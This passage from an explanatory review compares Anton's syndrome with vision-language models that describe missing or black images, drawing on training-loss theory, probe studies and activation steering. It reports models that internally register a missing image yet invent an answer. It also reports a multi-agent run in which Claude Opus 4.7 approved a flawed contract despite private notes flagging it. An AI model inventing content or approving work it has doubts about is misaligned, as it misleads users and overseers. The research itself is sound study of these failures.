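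The other group emphasises attention. In *Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Monai, Palacino and colleagues mapped 16 lesions from published cases of Anton's syndrome onto a standard brain. For comparison, they used lesions from 16 patients who had lost half their visual field, and mirrored each lesion onto the other side of the brain to imitate damage that would cause total blindness. The Anton's syndrome lesions extended across primary and higher visual cortex, whereas the comparison lesions clustered in the primary visual cortex or the white matter beneath the occipital cortex. The Anton's syndrome lesions also disconnected more of the temporal and parietal lobes and the insula.

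Monai and colleagues compared these results with those from 28 people who were unaware of their paralysis and 35 who knew about theirs. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis both involved disconnection in the right temporal and parietal white matter, and in frontal and parietal regions that direct attention. *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* (Pini, Bisio and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion. The comparison lesions are a weakness of the study, because nobody can know whether a person with such artificially doubled damage would have noticed being blind.

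In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of lesion network mapping in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), they examined more than 200 studies and concluded that the method yields almost the same network for any disorder. The method uses the same map of healthy connections for every lesion, so combining many lesions largely reproduces the map's general features. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that hypothetical lesions in random places gave essentially the same result.

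Developers of the method replied that researchers can remove the shared pattern by comparing patients with well-matched controls. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that the results were specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can solve the problem, while František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions.

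Kletenik and colleagues, who include Fox, compared people with and without awareness, which offers some protection. Their findings for vision also seem less vulnerable than those for movement. The pattern van den Heuvel kept finding across disorders involves the insula, the anterior cingulate and the frontal cortex. Two of these appear in the network for unawareness of weakness, but none appear in the network for unawareness of visual loss. Even so, the memory result needs confirmation from patients' own brain connections or from memory tests. The attention result has a similar limitation, because Pini and colleagues also used healthy brains to estimate disconnection.

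### Why partial loss might be easier to notice

Michel and colleagues predict from their framework that people should be more likely to notice a partial loss of vision than a complete one. Someone with some remaining vision has enough working visual cortex to form an expectation, and enough input to conflict with it. After a complete loss, there may be nothing left to form the expectation.

The man who had strokes five years apart fits this prediction, because he denied his blindness only after the second set, when he could no longer perceive even light. Patients who become aware of their blindness as some sight returns fit it too, although the passage of time and a decrease in confusion could also explain their awareness.

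Published rates seem to contradict the prediction. Studies have found that between 19% and 88% of people who lose half of their visual field are unaware of it, compared with Kertesz's figure of about 25% for cortical blindness. These rates can't settle the matter because they come from different tests at different times after the stroke, but they do show that the prediction needs a more exact definition of "partial". Someone who loses the left half of their field has lost part of their vision overall but may have lost all of it on the left. The prediction makes most sense for vision that is degraded rather than absent in a given area. A fair test would compare people with equally large blind areas who differ in how much light or movement they can still perceive there.

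### What remains conjecture

The framework comes from an opinion article that reinterprets published cases without new experiments. Its flexibility is useful because patients with Anton's syndrome differ, but it also makes the framework hard to refute. Filled-in input can explain a patient who describes objects, missing expectations one who describes nothing, and faulty metacognition one with frontal damage. Michel and colleagues also ask whether several failures might combine in one patient and, if so, how to tell them apart.

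None of the studies described here measured an error signal in a patient with Anton's syndrome. Researchers could look for one by giving a cue, such as a tone, click or touch, each time a light is about to flash, so that the patient learns to expect the flash, and recording the brain's response when the flash fails to register. They could then compare patients who deny their blindness with equally blind patients who admit it. A response only in those who admit it would support the idea that those who deny it lack the error signal, while a response in both groups would point to a failure at the level of belief. If neither group showed a response, the patients who know they are blind must have found out in some other way, perhaps from bumping into things or from what other people told them.

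## Why standard training does not penalise describing a missing image

A patient's brain should produce an error signal when the sight it expects doesn't arrive. Training software calculates a different kind of error and uses it to adjust a model. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this training error does little to make a model use its images and nothing to make it report a missing one. They prove part of this and assume the rest.

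### What the training loss measures

In standard training, a vision-language model receives a question and an image and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The software then computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability of the correct answer:

loss = −log p(correct answer | question, image)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit at 50% and 3.32 bits at 10%. The software adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average loss over the training examples.

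The average can't always reach zero, because the available information may leave the answer uncertain. The lowest average that any predictor can reach is the conditional entropy of the answer. Its symbol is H(A | Q) for a predictor that knows only the question, and H(A | Q, V) for one that also knows the image. The difference is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known:

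I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Ahmed and colleagues call this quantity "text-sufficiency", a confusing name, because it is smallest when the text is sufficient.

### The cost of ignoring the image

Their first proposition is that a model which ignores its images loses exactly I(A; V | Q) compared with the best model that uses them. The proof needs one fact about the loss. If the true probabilities of the answers are p and a model predicts r, then:

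average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities given the information it uses. The lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V) with the question and the image, and H(A | Q) with the question alone. The difference is I(A; V | Q).

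Suppose the training data contain 100 questions that ask, in the same words, whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The answer is "no" for 90 of them, and the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that reads every X-ray correctly loses nothing. A model that ignores them does best by giving "no" a probability of 90% each time, so it loses 0.152 bits on 90 questions and 3.322 bits on the other ten:

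(90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322) / 100 ≈ 0.47 bits per question

Ignoring the X-rays would add 1 bit to the loss per question if half of them showed fractures, but only 0.08 bits if one in a hundred did.

A 0.47-bit increase in loss is not negligible, and a model that uses the image has a lower loss as long as the image adds any information. The abstract of Ahmed and colleagues' paper places a model that ignores the image in the "optimal set" of the standard loss, but this is exactly true only if the image adds nothing. The paper's proposition is worded more carefully and counts such a model as near-optimal if its loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The model in the fracture example is near-optimal with a tolerance of half a bit, but not with a tenth of a bit.

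It is unknown how much the image adds in a frontier model's training data. As a rough check, Ahmed and colleagues compared five models' accuracy on benchmark questions with and without the images. The table shows five of their ten subjects.

| Questions about | Mostly | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Answered when the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | Open-ended | 12% | 89% | 39% |
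| Infographics | Open-ended | 34% | 88% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays | Yes/no and open-ended | 31% | 67% | 48% |
| Microscope images | Multiple choice | 57% | 60% | 86% |
| Expert medical cases | Multiple choice | 41% | 43% | 80% |

For the last two subjects, the images hardly improved accuracy, so a model trained on similar questions would lose little by ignoring them. However, these figures don't measure I(A; V | Q), because an image can make a model more confident in the right answer, and so lower its loss, without changing which answer it picks.

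The models answered without an image more often in subjects where the image added less, with a correlation of −0.87 across the ten subjects. But among questions of the same format, the correlation was close to zero for multiple-choice (−0.07) and open-ended questions (−0.05), though it was −0.48 for a small group of yes/no questions. The pattern may therefore depend more on whether a question offers a list of options than on how much the image adds. This doesn't contradict the first proposition, which concerns images that the model does receive.

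### Does training find the shortcut?

The proposition compares the best model of each kind. It assumes that a model can represent any set of answer probabilities, and it concerns the average over all possible data rather than a finite training set. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which kind training will produce.

They suggest that training favours text because developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of it. Such a model can predict many answers before it has learned to use images, which leaves less error for the images to correct. In this kind of training, each answer's score is pushed in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and the right one, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the fracture example, a model that already gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average gap of 0.18,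 compared with 0.5 for a model that starts from even odds. The push to learn from the X-rays is therefore weaker, though it doesn't disappear.

Asadi and colleagues had already proposed something similar. They point out that a person in the model's place would naturally look at the picture, since people haven't memorised an enormous body of text. A model that has memorised so much text may instead learn to take "the shortest route to the correct answer", as they put it. They offer this as a hypothesis. Testing it requires experiments that vary the training, because the mathematics allows a model to learn this shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it will.

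Developers could increase the penalty for ignoring images by removing predictable questions from the training data. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that this would reduce mirages that come from text shortcuts but not those that come from invented images. Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition implies a further limit. In the fracture example, balancing the answers would raise the penalty for ignoring the X-rays from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but no training example would show the model what to do without an X-ray.

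### Inputs that training never covers

The second proposition uses the fact that the loss is an average over the training examples. If every example comes with a suitable image, the loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong.

Two models could give identical answers to all 100 fracture questions, each of which includes an X-ray, but respond differently when the X-ray is missing. One replies that no image has arrived, and the other describes a broken wrist. Their training loss is the same, so training does not favour the first. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all include an X-ray too.

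This follows almost directly from the definition of the loss, but it explains more about mirages than the first proposition does. It applies even to a model that reads every supplied image perfectly. Conversely, a model could ignore every image in its training data and still decline when it receives none. Using images and reporting their absence are separate abilities, and training can produce one without the other.

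A model's earlier training on text may help explain why it describes a missing image, which the lack of a penalty alone doesn't explain. Text from the web often includes captions, quiz answers and medical reports without the pictures they refer to, and a model lowers its loss by predicting that text well. When no image arrives, the input is text alone, so the model may continue as such documents do. If so, training on text rewards describing unseen pictures. The propositions don't cover this possibility, because they concern only training examples with images.

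### Averaging over likely images

To predict what a model will describe, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption. They suppose that the model considers the images that its training makes likely for the question, works out its answer to each, and averages the results:

p(answer | question, no image) = sum over images of p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

Suppose 60% of the mole photographs in a model's training data show melanoma, and the model recognises them all correctly. It would then diagnose melanoma 60% of the time when asked about a missing photograph, even if only 5% of the moles that people ask about were melanomas. Noteworthy images are more likely than ordinary ones to enter a training collection, which is how Ahmed and colleagues explain the excess of disease in Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from missing images.

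They then approximate the average by the single most likely image. With that image, the model in the example would diagnose melanoma every time. The approximation works only if one kind of image is much more likely than the rest. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied when Asadi and colleagues changed only the random seed, which is more consistent with averaging over many images than with imagining a single one.

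Even so, the variation is not evidence that the model considered any images. If the model's estimate of which images are likely matches its training data, averaging over those images gives p(answer | question), the best prediction from the text alone. In the fracture example, averaging over 90 normal X-rays and ten with fractures gives "no" a probability of 90%, as does ignoring the X-rays. An excess of melanoma diagnoses could likewise come from text in which questions about moles often lead to melanoma. The spurious images and text shortcuts that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose could therefore produce the same mixture of answers. The proved part of the second proposition applies to both, since the loss penalises neither.

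The assumption also makes it hard to explain why some models sometimes decline to answer. If a model's replies without an image matched its average behaviour over suitable images, a model that almost never declines when it has such an image would almost never decline without one. Yet GPT-6 Astra pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer for nearly half of the laboratory questions described earlier, so something other than averaging must have produced those replies.

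### Models that have learned about missing images

The most serious objection to this account is that models do encounter missing images in training. People write online about attachments that didn't arrive, and language models learn from that text. Some datasets of questions about images include unanswerable ones. One of them, VizWiz, contains questions from blind people about photographs they took. GPT-5 Thinking's training, as described earlier, also included tasks with missing inputs, so the premise of the second proposition is false for that model at least.

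Some evidence suggests that models learn from this. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three frontier models and found that they rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. But the models abstained more readily when the image or text was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory. When it was degraded or contradictory, they tried to reconcile the evidence.

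But general exposure to text isn't enough. OpenAI's o3 had presumably learned from plenty of text about missing attachments, yet it failed OpenAI's missing-chart test far more often than GPT-5 Thinking. This supports the idea behind the second proposition, because the behaviour changed when training covered the missing input.

The improvement also seems fairly specific to missing charts. OpenAI tested both models on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are ambiguous, unanswerable or based on false premises. GPT-5 Thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller gain than on missing charts. OpenAI reports that answers to questions about missing charts later became more common from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, even though deceptive replies in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

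The best reply to the objection is an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, who trained the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, using only suitable images and correct answers. Its mirage rate on black and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, so a modest amount of standard training nearly erased whatever the model had learned about unsuitable images. Its accuracy with suitable images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, so by the usual measure the model had improved.

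The increase may partly have come from the brevity of the correct answers in the training set. They were typically about three tokens long, and a model that learns to reply so briefly has little room to comment on the image. An instruction to answer directly was enough on its own to raise the original model's mirage rate to 89.9%. The experiment still shows that training on correct answers can make mirages more common, but not how much of the increase came from a weaker tendency to check the image. Training on the same images with longer answers would help to separate the two causes.

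### Error in training and error while answering

The loss differs from the error signal that patients seem to lack in what it compares and when it arises. During training, software compares the model's answer with the correct one and then changes the weights. When someone later uses the model, there is no correct answer to compare with, and the weights usually stay the same. In the framework of Michel and colleagues, the error signal arises at the moment of looking, and the brain uses its own expectation instead of a correct answer from outside.

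*The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a comparator in the cognitive awareness model that detects mismatches between intended and actual performance. The loss is more like this comparator, but the comparator can make a person aware of a failure, whereas the loss changes a model's weights without giving the model any knowledge of what it got wrong.

An error during training can still build a detector that works while the model is answering. If training includes examples with missing images, and the correct response is to decline, the loss rewards any internal activity that distinguishes a missing image from a suitable one and steers the reply accordingly. Without such examples, the activations may still differ, since a black image produces different image tokens from a photograph, but the loss does not train the model to act on the difference.

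Researchers can also measure how much a model depends on an image as it answers. *MIRL* (2026) does this for each token by subtracting the model's uncertainty about the next token with the image from its uncertainty without it. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses a similar subtraction, and *NoLan* treats a value near zero for a whole reply as a sign of hallucination. The formula resembles I(A; V | Q), which is low when the image is unnecessary in the training data. But this measure describes the model, so a low value means that the image has little effect on the reply.

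Neither value by itself indicates an error. A correct answer can have a low value if the question already makes the answer obvious. When there is no image, the predictions with and without it are the same, so the measure is zero whether the model describes a fracture or says the X-ray is missing.

### Losing a signal and never learning one

The 61-year-old man who reported a white coat could see before his second haemorrhage. Patients like him lose a sense that used to work, along with whatever signals normally accompany it. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues stress that damage to both occipital lobes is not enough to cause the unawareness, so something else must also fail, and an explanation of Anton's syndrome has to identify it. Mirages may not require any failure, since a model that never learned to report missing images can produce them while working exactly as its training shaped it.

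Experience of darkness and closed eyes gives people no practice at noticing that their own visual cortex has stopped working, because it still works in both cases. A first stroke is therefore as unfamiliar to the brain as a missing image is to a model trained only on suitable images. But patients can keep learning, and most become aware of their blindness over days or weeks, whereas a user who tells a model that the image is missing normally corrects it only for that conversation.

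A closer counterpart to Anton's syndrome would be a model that had learned to report missing images and then lost the ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes close to this after further training, because the original model flagged many unsuitable images and the retrained one hardly ever did. But the retrained model's mirage rate alone can't show whether the training removed the internal trace of an unsuitable image or only stopped that trace from affecting the reply.

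## Models that register the missing image and describe one anyway

A model's description of an image it never received doesn't show whether the model internally registered that the image was missing. Hong and Quan tested for this by replacing real images with black ones and measuring how the models' probabilities changed. In more than a quarter of their tests, the probabilities changed substantially but the model still invented an answer. This is the main evidence against the idea that mirages occur because models lack an error signal, although black images are a special case.

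### Measuring whether a black image registers

Hong and Quan tested nine models with publicly available weights, because their method needs detailed probabilities that closed models don't provide. They gave each model the same 1,000 questions. Of these, 350 asked whether an object was present, 250 asked about positions, 250 required outside knowledge and 150 asked for a count. They asked each question twice, once with its real image and once with a black image of the same size.

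They first measured whether the black image made the model likelier to say that the image was black. They wrote six statements, such as "The image is completely black", and calculated how probable each was as a reply. With S for the average log-probability of a statement's tokens, the score is:

LAD = the largest value, over all statements a, of S(a | black image, question) − S(a | real image, question)

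LAD stands for Latent Anomaly Detection. If a statement's average log-probability rises from −4 to −1, its score is 3, meaning each token is on average about 20 times more likely. Hong and Quan count the black image as registered if the score exceeds 1.5, or about 4.5 times more likely per token.

Next they measured how far the black image shifted the probabilities of the answer. The Visual Necessity Score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

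VNS = KL(P(next token | real image, question) ‖ P(next token | black image, question))

They averaged the divergence over the 30% of positions where it was largest, and set the threshold at 1. Suppose that at one position, the model gives "two" a probability of 90% and "three" 10% when it sees a real image. If the probabilities change to 50% each with the black image, the divergence is 0.37. If they change to 20% and 80%, it is 1.15. So a score below the threshold can still include a noticeable shift.

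Finally, they had another language model judge whether the model committed to an answer or declined in each reply to the black image. In a manual check of 200 samples, this judge was about 95% accurate.

### Four outcomes

The three measurements sort the 9,000 model-question pairs into four groups. The last column combines several of Hong and Quan's figures to show how many replies in each group contained an invented answer.

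| Hong and Quan's name | Effect of the black image | Pairs | Share | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | LAD at or below 1.5 | 500 | 5.6% | 494 |
| Language Shortcut | LAD above 1.5, VNS at or below 1 | 1,672 | 18.6% | 1,167 |
| Visual Sycophancy | Both scores above their thresholds; the model answered | 2,529 | 28.1% | 2,529 |
| Robust Refusal | Both scores above their thresholds; the model declined | 4,299 | 47.8% | 0 |

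The models invented 4,190 answers, and by Hong and Quan's measure, the black image had registered in 88% of them. The share depends on the threshold, but it would still be more than half if each token had to become 12 times more likely instead of 4.5 times. The distinction between Language Shortcut and Visual Sycophancy is less robust. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2 reduces the share of pairs classed as Visual Sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

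Some of these answers may be defensible, since "No" is a true answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" when the picture is black. But such answers probably don't account for the result, because Visual Sycophancy was about as common on questions that required outside knowledge (29.3%) as on those about whether an object was present (29.1%).

Earlier versions of the paper put Visual Sycophancy at 75.9% and Robust Refusal at zero. Hong and Quan had compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of their best fixed statement, and counted the reply as an invention if it was more likely. A model's own reply is nearly always more likely than a sentence someone else wrote, even when it is a refusal, so the rule counted 4,299 refusals as inventions. It put 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's pairs under Visual Sycophancy, although that model invented an answer only 1.1% of the time. The corrected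 version withdraws the claim that models had stopped refusing.

Two people who didn't know the scores also read a sample of the replies. In 20 of the 25 Visual Sycophancy cases they agreed on, the model answered directly and gave no sign that the image was black, so a user could not have told that the model had registered it.

### What the probes detected

Hong and Quan also trained linear probes to tell black images from real ones, using the activations at the last token of the text. At the best layer, the probes were at least 99% accurate for every model. For eight of the nine models, accuracy exceeded 99.6% from the first layer onwards. The probe for the ninth, Llama-3.2-11B, which receives the image through cross-attention, failed at the first layer but reached 100% by the fourth.

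A probe trained on randomly assigned labels did no better than chance, so the method doesn't find a difference between arbitrary sets of activations. Probes also separated random noise from real images.

The same nine models invented answers at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%, so near-perfect probe accuracy is almost no help in predicting how a model will reply. Molmo2-4B, which had the highest rate, had a LAD score at or below the threshold on 42.8% of questions, even though its activations distinguished black images from real ones almost perfectly. "Perceptual Blindness" is a misleading name for that group, because information about the image had reached the language model but had little effect on the probability of saying that the image was black.

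### Similar scores, different replies

| Model | Average LAD | Visual Sycophancy | Robust Refusal | All invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.32 | 0.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.97 | 3.9% | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.02 | 4.3% | 66.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.17 | 40.1% | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.85 | 25.5% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 3.24 | 34.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
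| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.64 | 40.2% | 18.4% | 76.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.12 | 71.8% | 8.1% | 91.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 1.58 | 31.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% |

Hong and Quan contrast Pixtral-12B with the Qwen3-VL models. The black image registered in about 95% of Pixtral's pairs, but Pixtral mentioned it in only two of 1,000 replies. Qwen3-VL-32B nearly always declined. Pixtral's signal may just have been too weak, since the black image had a much larger effect on Qwen3-VL's LAD score.

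LLaVA-NeXT-7B's results make that explanation less likely. Its average score was slightly lower than Pixtral's, but it invented answers 14.2% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Pixtral. At least between these two models, the difference seems to arise after the model has registered the black image.

Hong and Quan report that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often, which holds for Llama-3.2-Vision but not for Qwen2.5-VL. In Llama, the rate rose from 45.8% for the 11-billion-parameter model to 76.4% for the 90-billion one, while in Qwen2.5-VL the overall rate fell slightly with size. The share of Visual Sycophancy rose in both families, from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama and from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. The larger Qwen model's answers depended on the image more often, which moved many of its pairs out of the Language Shortcut group. Both larger models ran at lower numerical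 precision than the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

A model's generation mattered more than its size. Qwen3-VL-8B is about as large as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but invented answers about a tenth as often. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model replies, caused the drop, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes between the generations.

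### A trace of blackness is not yet an error signal

The statement "The image is completely black" becomes more likely when the image is black because it is then true. A model could produce this effect just by describing its input correctly, whereas an error signal, as the term is used here, requires comparing the input with what the model predicted from the question.

Hong and Quan's tests of different statements suggest that the models mainly registered that the image was black or blank. When they recalculated the scores for three models using a single statement to that effect, at least 95% of the original labels stayed the same. With only a statement such as "I cannot determine the answer from this image", between 4% and 29% stayed the same, and many pairs moved into the unregistered group. The black image evidently raised the probability of this kind of statement much less than that of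 a statement about the image. But one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly always declined, so a small rise in the probability of saying the question was unanswerable doesn't rule out an error signal.

A better test would ask different questions about the same black image. The image conflicts with "How many dogs are there?" but not with "What colour is this picture?" The activations should differ between the two questions if they mark a mismatch, but not if they only encode blackness.

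### From black images to absent ones

A black image supplies a full set of image tokens, all encoding the same unusual content, so it should be one of the easiest faults to detect. Even among inputs that contain an image, a model's rate of invented answers on one kind doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. Pixtral invented answers to 91.0% of questions with a black image but 52.3% with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented fewer with a black image (45.8%) than with noise (67.9%). Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost never invented an answer for a black image, reported seeing objects from the question in 14.3% of unrelated pictures.

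The contrast may be even greater when the image is absent. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) asked models about pairs of photographs showing the same scene from different positions. When they removed the photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of the questions. This is only loosely comparable with its 98.0% refusal rate on black images, because the tasks differ. *OneScene-Bench* questions call for a number, a yes or no, or a choice between two objects, which may discourage refusals as strict output formats did for GPT-5.2. Still, the result suggests that a model that reports black images will not necessarily report missing ones.

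GPT-5.2's results also suggest that a model can detect a missing image without reporting it. It declined more questions about missing charts under the lenient format than under the strict one, so under the strict format it probably failed to report some missing charts that it could have reported.

Ben-Levi and colleagues came closest to a probe study of absent images, but their probes predicted whether a reply was mirage-like, not whether an image was present.

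Even a successful probe for absent images would be hard to interpret. A model's activations might separately encode that the question mentions a picture and that the input contains no image tokens. A linear probe could then detect the missing image by combining these two facts, even if the model never combined them.

### Whether the models use what a probe can read

A signal that a probe can read may have no influence on the reply. Hong and Quan accept this limit and claim only that the black image registers. They also have experimental evidence. Replacing a real image with a black one changed Qwen3-VL's reply and Pixtral's probability distribution, so some trace of the black image must have affected the output in both models. It is still unknown which activations carried that effect, and why it led to a refusal in one model and an invented answer in the other.

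Hong and Quan cite Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, as a reason for caution. Zhang examined yes/no questions that three models had answered wrongly with the image present. In 68% to 91% of these errors, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer. Zhang then tested whether that information affected the answer by copying activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching, and the answer almost never changed.

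This result is weaker than it looks. Zhang copied activations only from questions with the opposite right answer. When a model wrongly answered "no", for example, the copied activations came from a question it had correctly answered "no". Even if the model relied on them completely, it would still answer "no". The middle layers may also just lean towards "yes". They favoured the right answer in at least 95% of errors where that answer was "yes", but in fewer than 5% where it was "no".

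The position of the copied activations matters as well. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared pictures of ordinary objects with altered versions, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Copying activations at the last token left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged, and copying them at the text tokens changed at most 2%. Copying them at the image tokens had most of the effect of copying the whole sequence.

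Hong and Quan's probes read the last text token. The signal they found there may be a by-product, while the image tokens mostly determine whether the model declines. If so, a model that declines when given a black image may be relying on image tokens, which don't exist when no image is given.

Other studies also find that models don't always use the information that can be decoded from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that vision models trained to count objects held some decodable information they didn't use, and used some information that couldn't be decoded. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate that two models had encoded the necessary visual evidence in 84.4% and 70.0% of their errors about objects' colours, materials and shapes. Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where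 a probe had found the evidence as where it had not, which suggests the models could use the evidence, at least with help. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) used a model's neuron activations to detect when a question mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, then intervened to correct the answer.

### Changing the refusal signal

Two groups have altered models' activations to make them decline to answer more often, in both cases with images present. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used questions that could not be answered from the accompanying picture. They averaged a model's activations separately for the questions it refused and the questions it answered, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding that direction to the activations made the model refuse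 somewhat more often, without making it refuse to describe ordinary pictures.

The experiment shows that the direction can influence the reply, but Suresh and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the model normally uses the direction to judge whether a picture contains enough evidence. A direction derived from refusals may represent a general readiness to refuse. They also caution that a refusal doesn't prove the model recognised the missing evidence, since it may refuse for safety reasons or give no reason.

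In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) worked with smaller components of the activations, some more active when a model abstained and others when it answered. They strengthened the first group and suppressed the second while the model processed the prompt. This improved the balance between answering and abstaining most clearly when the picture or the answer options didn't suit the question. It helped less when the only fault was that the correct option was missing. They conclude that no single signal governs abstention, which is another reason not to assume that a signal for black images would also apply to absent ones.

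None of these experiments altered a signal for an absent image. To test such a signal directly, researchers could take a model that usually reports missing images, find the activations that distinguish requests with missing images from complete ones, and remove the difference. If the model then began to describe the missing images, the signal would have been necessary for its refusals. Adding the same signal to a model that rarely declines would show whether that model lacks the signal or has it but doesn't act on it.

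### Anosognosia or anosodiaphoria

The comparison with anosodiaphoria mentioned earlier comes from the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, who studied a related failure in text models. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents, such as a limit on liability that a later section cancels. Five copies of a model each reviewed part of a document, and the system combined their reviews into one report. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 missed all four contradictions in a contract and approved the work. Yet in private notes collected during the task, two of the copies had written that the contract's terms consistently favoured one party.

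Fukui prefers the term "anosodiaphoria" (indifference to an acknowledged deficit) to "anosognosia" because the notes suggest that the model had recognised the fault. Fukui uses "anosodiaphoria" only to describe behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism or whether a model has feelings.

The evidence for this reading is thin. Fukui couldn't measure how often it happens, because an automated judge was right in only 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged. The copies may also have detected less than Fukui supposes, because detecting that a contract favours one side is different from detecting that two of its clauses contradict each other.

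Anosodiaphoria fits only some replies from models that receive a black image. A patient with the condition admits the deficit when asked about it. In Hong and Quan's sample, annotators found some acknowledgement of the black image in about a fifth of the Visual Sycophancy replies. A model that mentions the black image and then answers anyway resembles such a patient. Pixtral almost never mentions it. Anosognosia is the closer term for Pixtral, because doctors diagnose it from what patients say, and patients with it can adjust to a loss they don't acknowledge.

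"Visual Sycophancy" is a less suitable name than either, because it suggests the model is trying to please someone. Hong and Quan say they don't mean this and that their tests put no pressure on the model. They offer "visual akrasia" as an alternative, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

### Failures of input and failures of computation

Michel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in patients, and the distinction also helps with models. In an input failure, the metacognitive system receives noisy, corrupted or incomplete signals, as in patients whose mental images fill in for sight or who can't form expectations of what they should see. In a computation failure, the metacognitive system itself is faulty and draws the wrong conclusion whatever signals it receives.

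Pixtral's response to black images looks more like a computation failure than an input failure, since information about the fault is available but doesn't lead the model to report it. An absent image could cause either kind. It is an input failure if nothing in the activations reflects the conflict between the question and the missing image tokens.

Michel and colleagues note that a metacognitive system may work poorly because of a lesion or because its normal computations are imperfect. The second possibility fits models. Based on Ahmed and colleagues' argument about training, the imperfection could arise because a model trained only on suitable images never learned to connect the trace of an unsuitable one with a refusal.

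The evidence for computation failures is weaker in patients than in models, because it comes mainly from the few patients with frontal damage. Levine's patient, who knew that he couldn't count the doctor's fingers but insisted that he could see well, may be another example. His case is also hard to interpret, since Michel and colleagues list it among the cases where cognitive deficits might have contributed to the unawareness. Pixtral, by contrast, attempts the task and doesn't mention the fault.

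## Partial blindness, and images that are supplied but ignored

Most people with damaged sight can still see something, and most images that users send to a model do arrive. Faults can be harder to notice in these cases than when a person is totally blind or an image is missing, because a person with some sight gets many things right, and so does a model that makes little use of its image.

### Losing half of the visual field

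Hemianopia is the loss of half the visual field. Michel and colleagues collected six estimates of the share of people with hemianopia who are unaware of it: 19%, 41%, 55%, 62%, 85% and 88%.

Timing may explain part of this range. The 19% figure comes from patients tested within a week of their stroke, and the 62% figure from patients tested within 24 hours, who had had less time to discover their visual loss by bumping into things. The choice of patients may matter too. The 88% comes from Bisiach and colleagues, whose patients all had damage on the right side of the brain.

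Studies also measure different things. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* describes 479 people with visual field loss, 16% of whom did not complain of it. About 11% of the 479 reported no visual symptoms, so some of those who did not complain of field loss evidently complained of a different visual problem. A person can also know about a loss without complaining, so complaints are a poor measure of awareness.

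Unlike people with Anton's syndrome, people with hemianopia rarely confabulate, and they usually accept that they have lost vision once a clinician demonstrates it by mapping their visual field, though some remain unaware for months even then. In terms of the five steps, most can form the right belief and report it when the evidence comes from outside. They seem to lack only the internal error signal, so its absence explains their unawareness better than it explains that of patients with Anton's syndrome who reject the proof.

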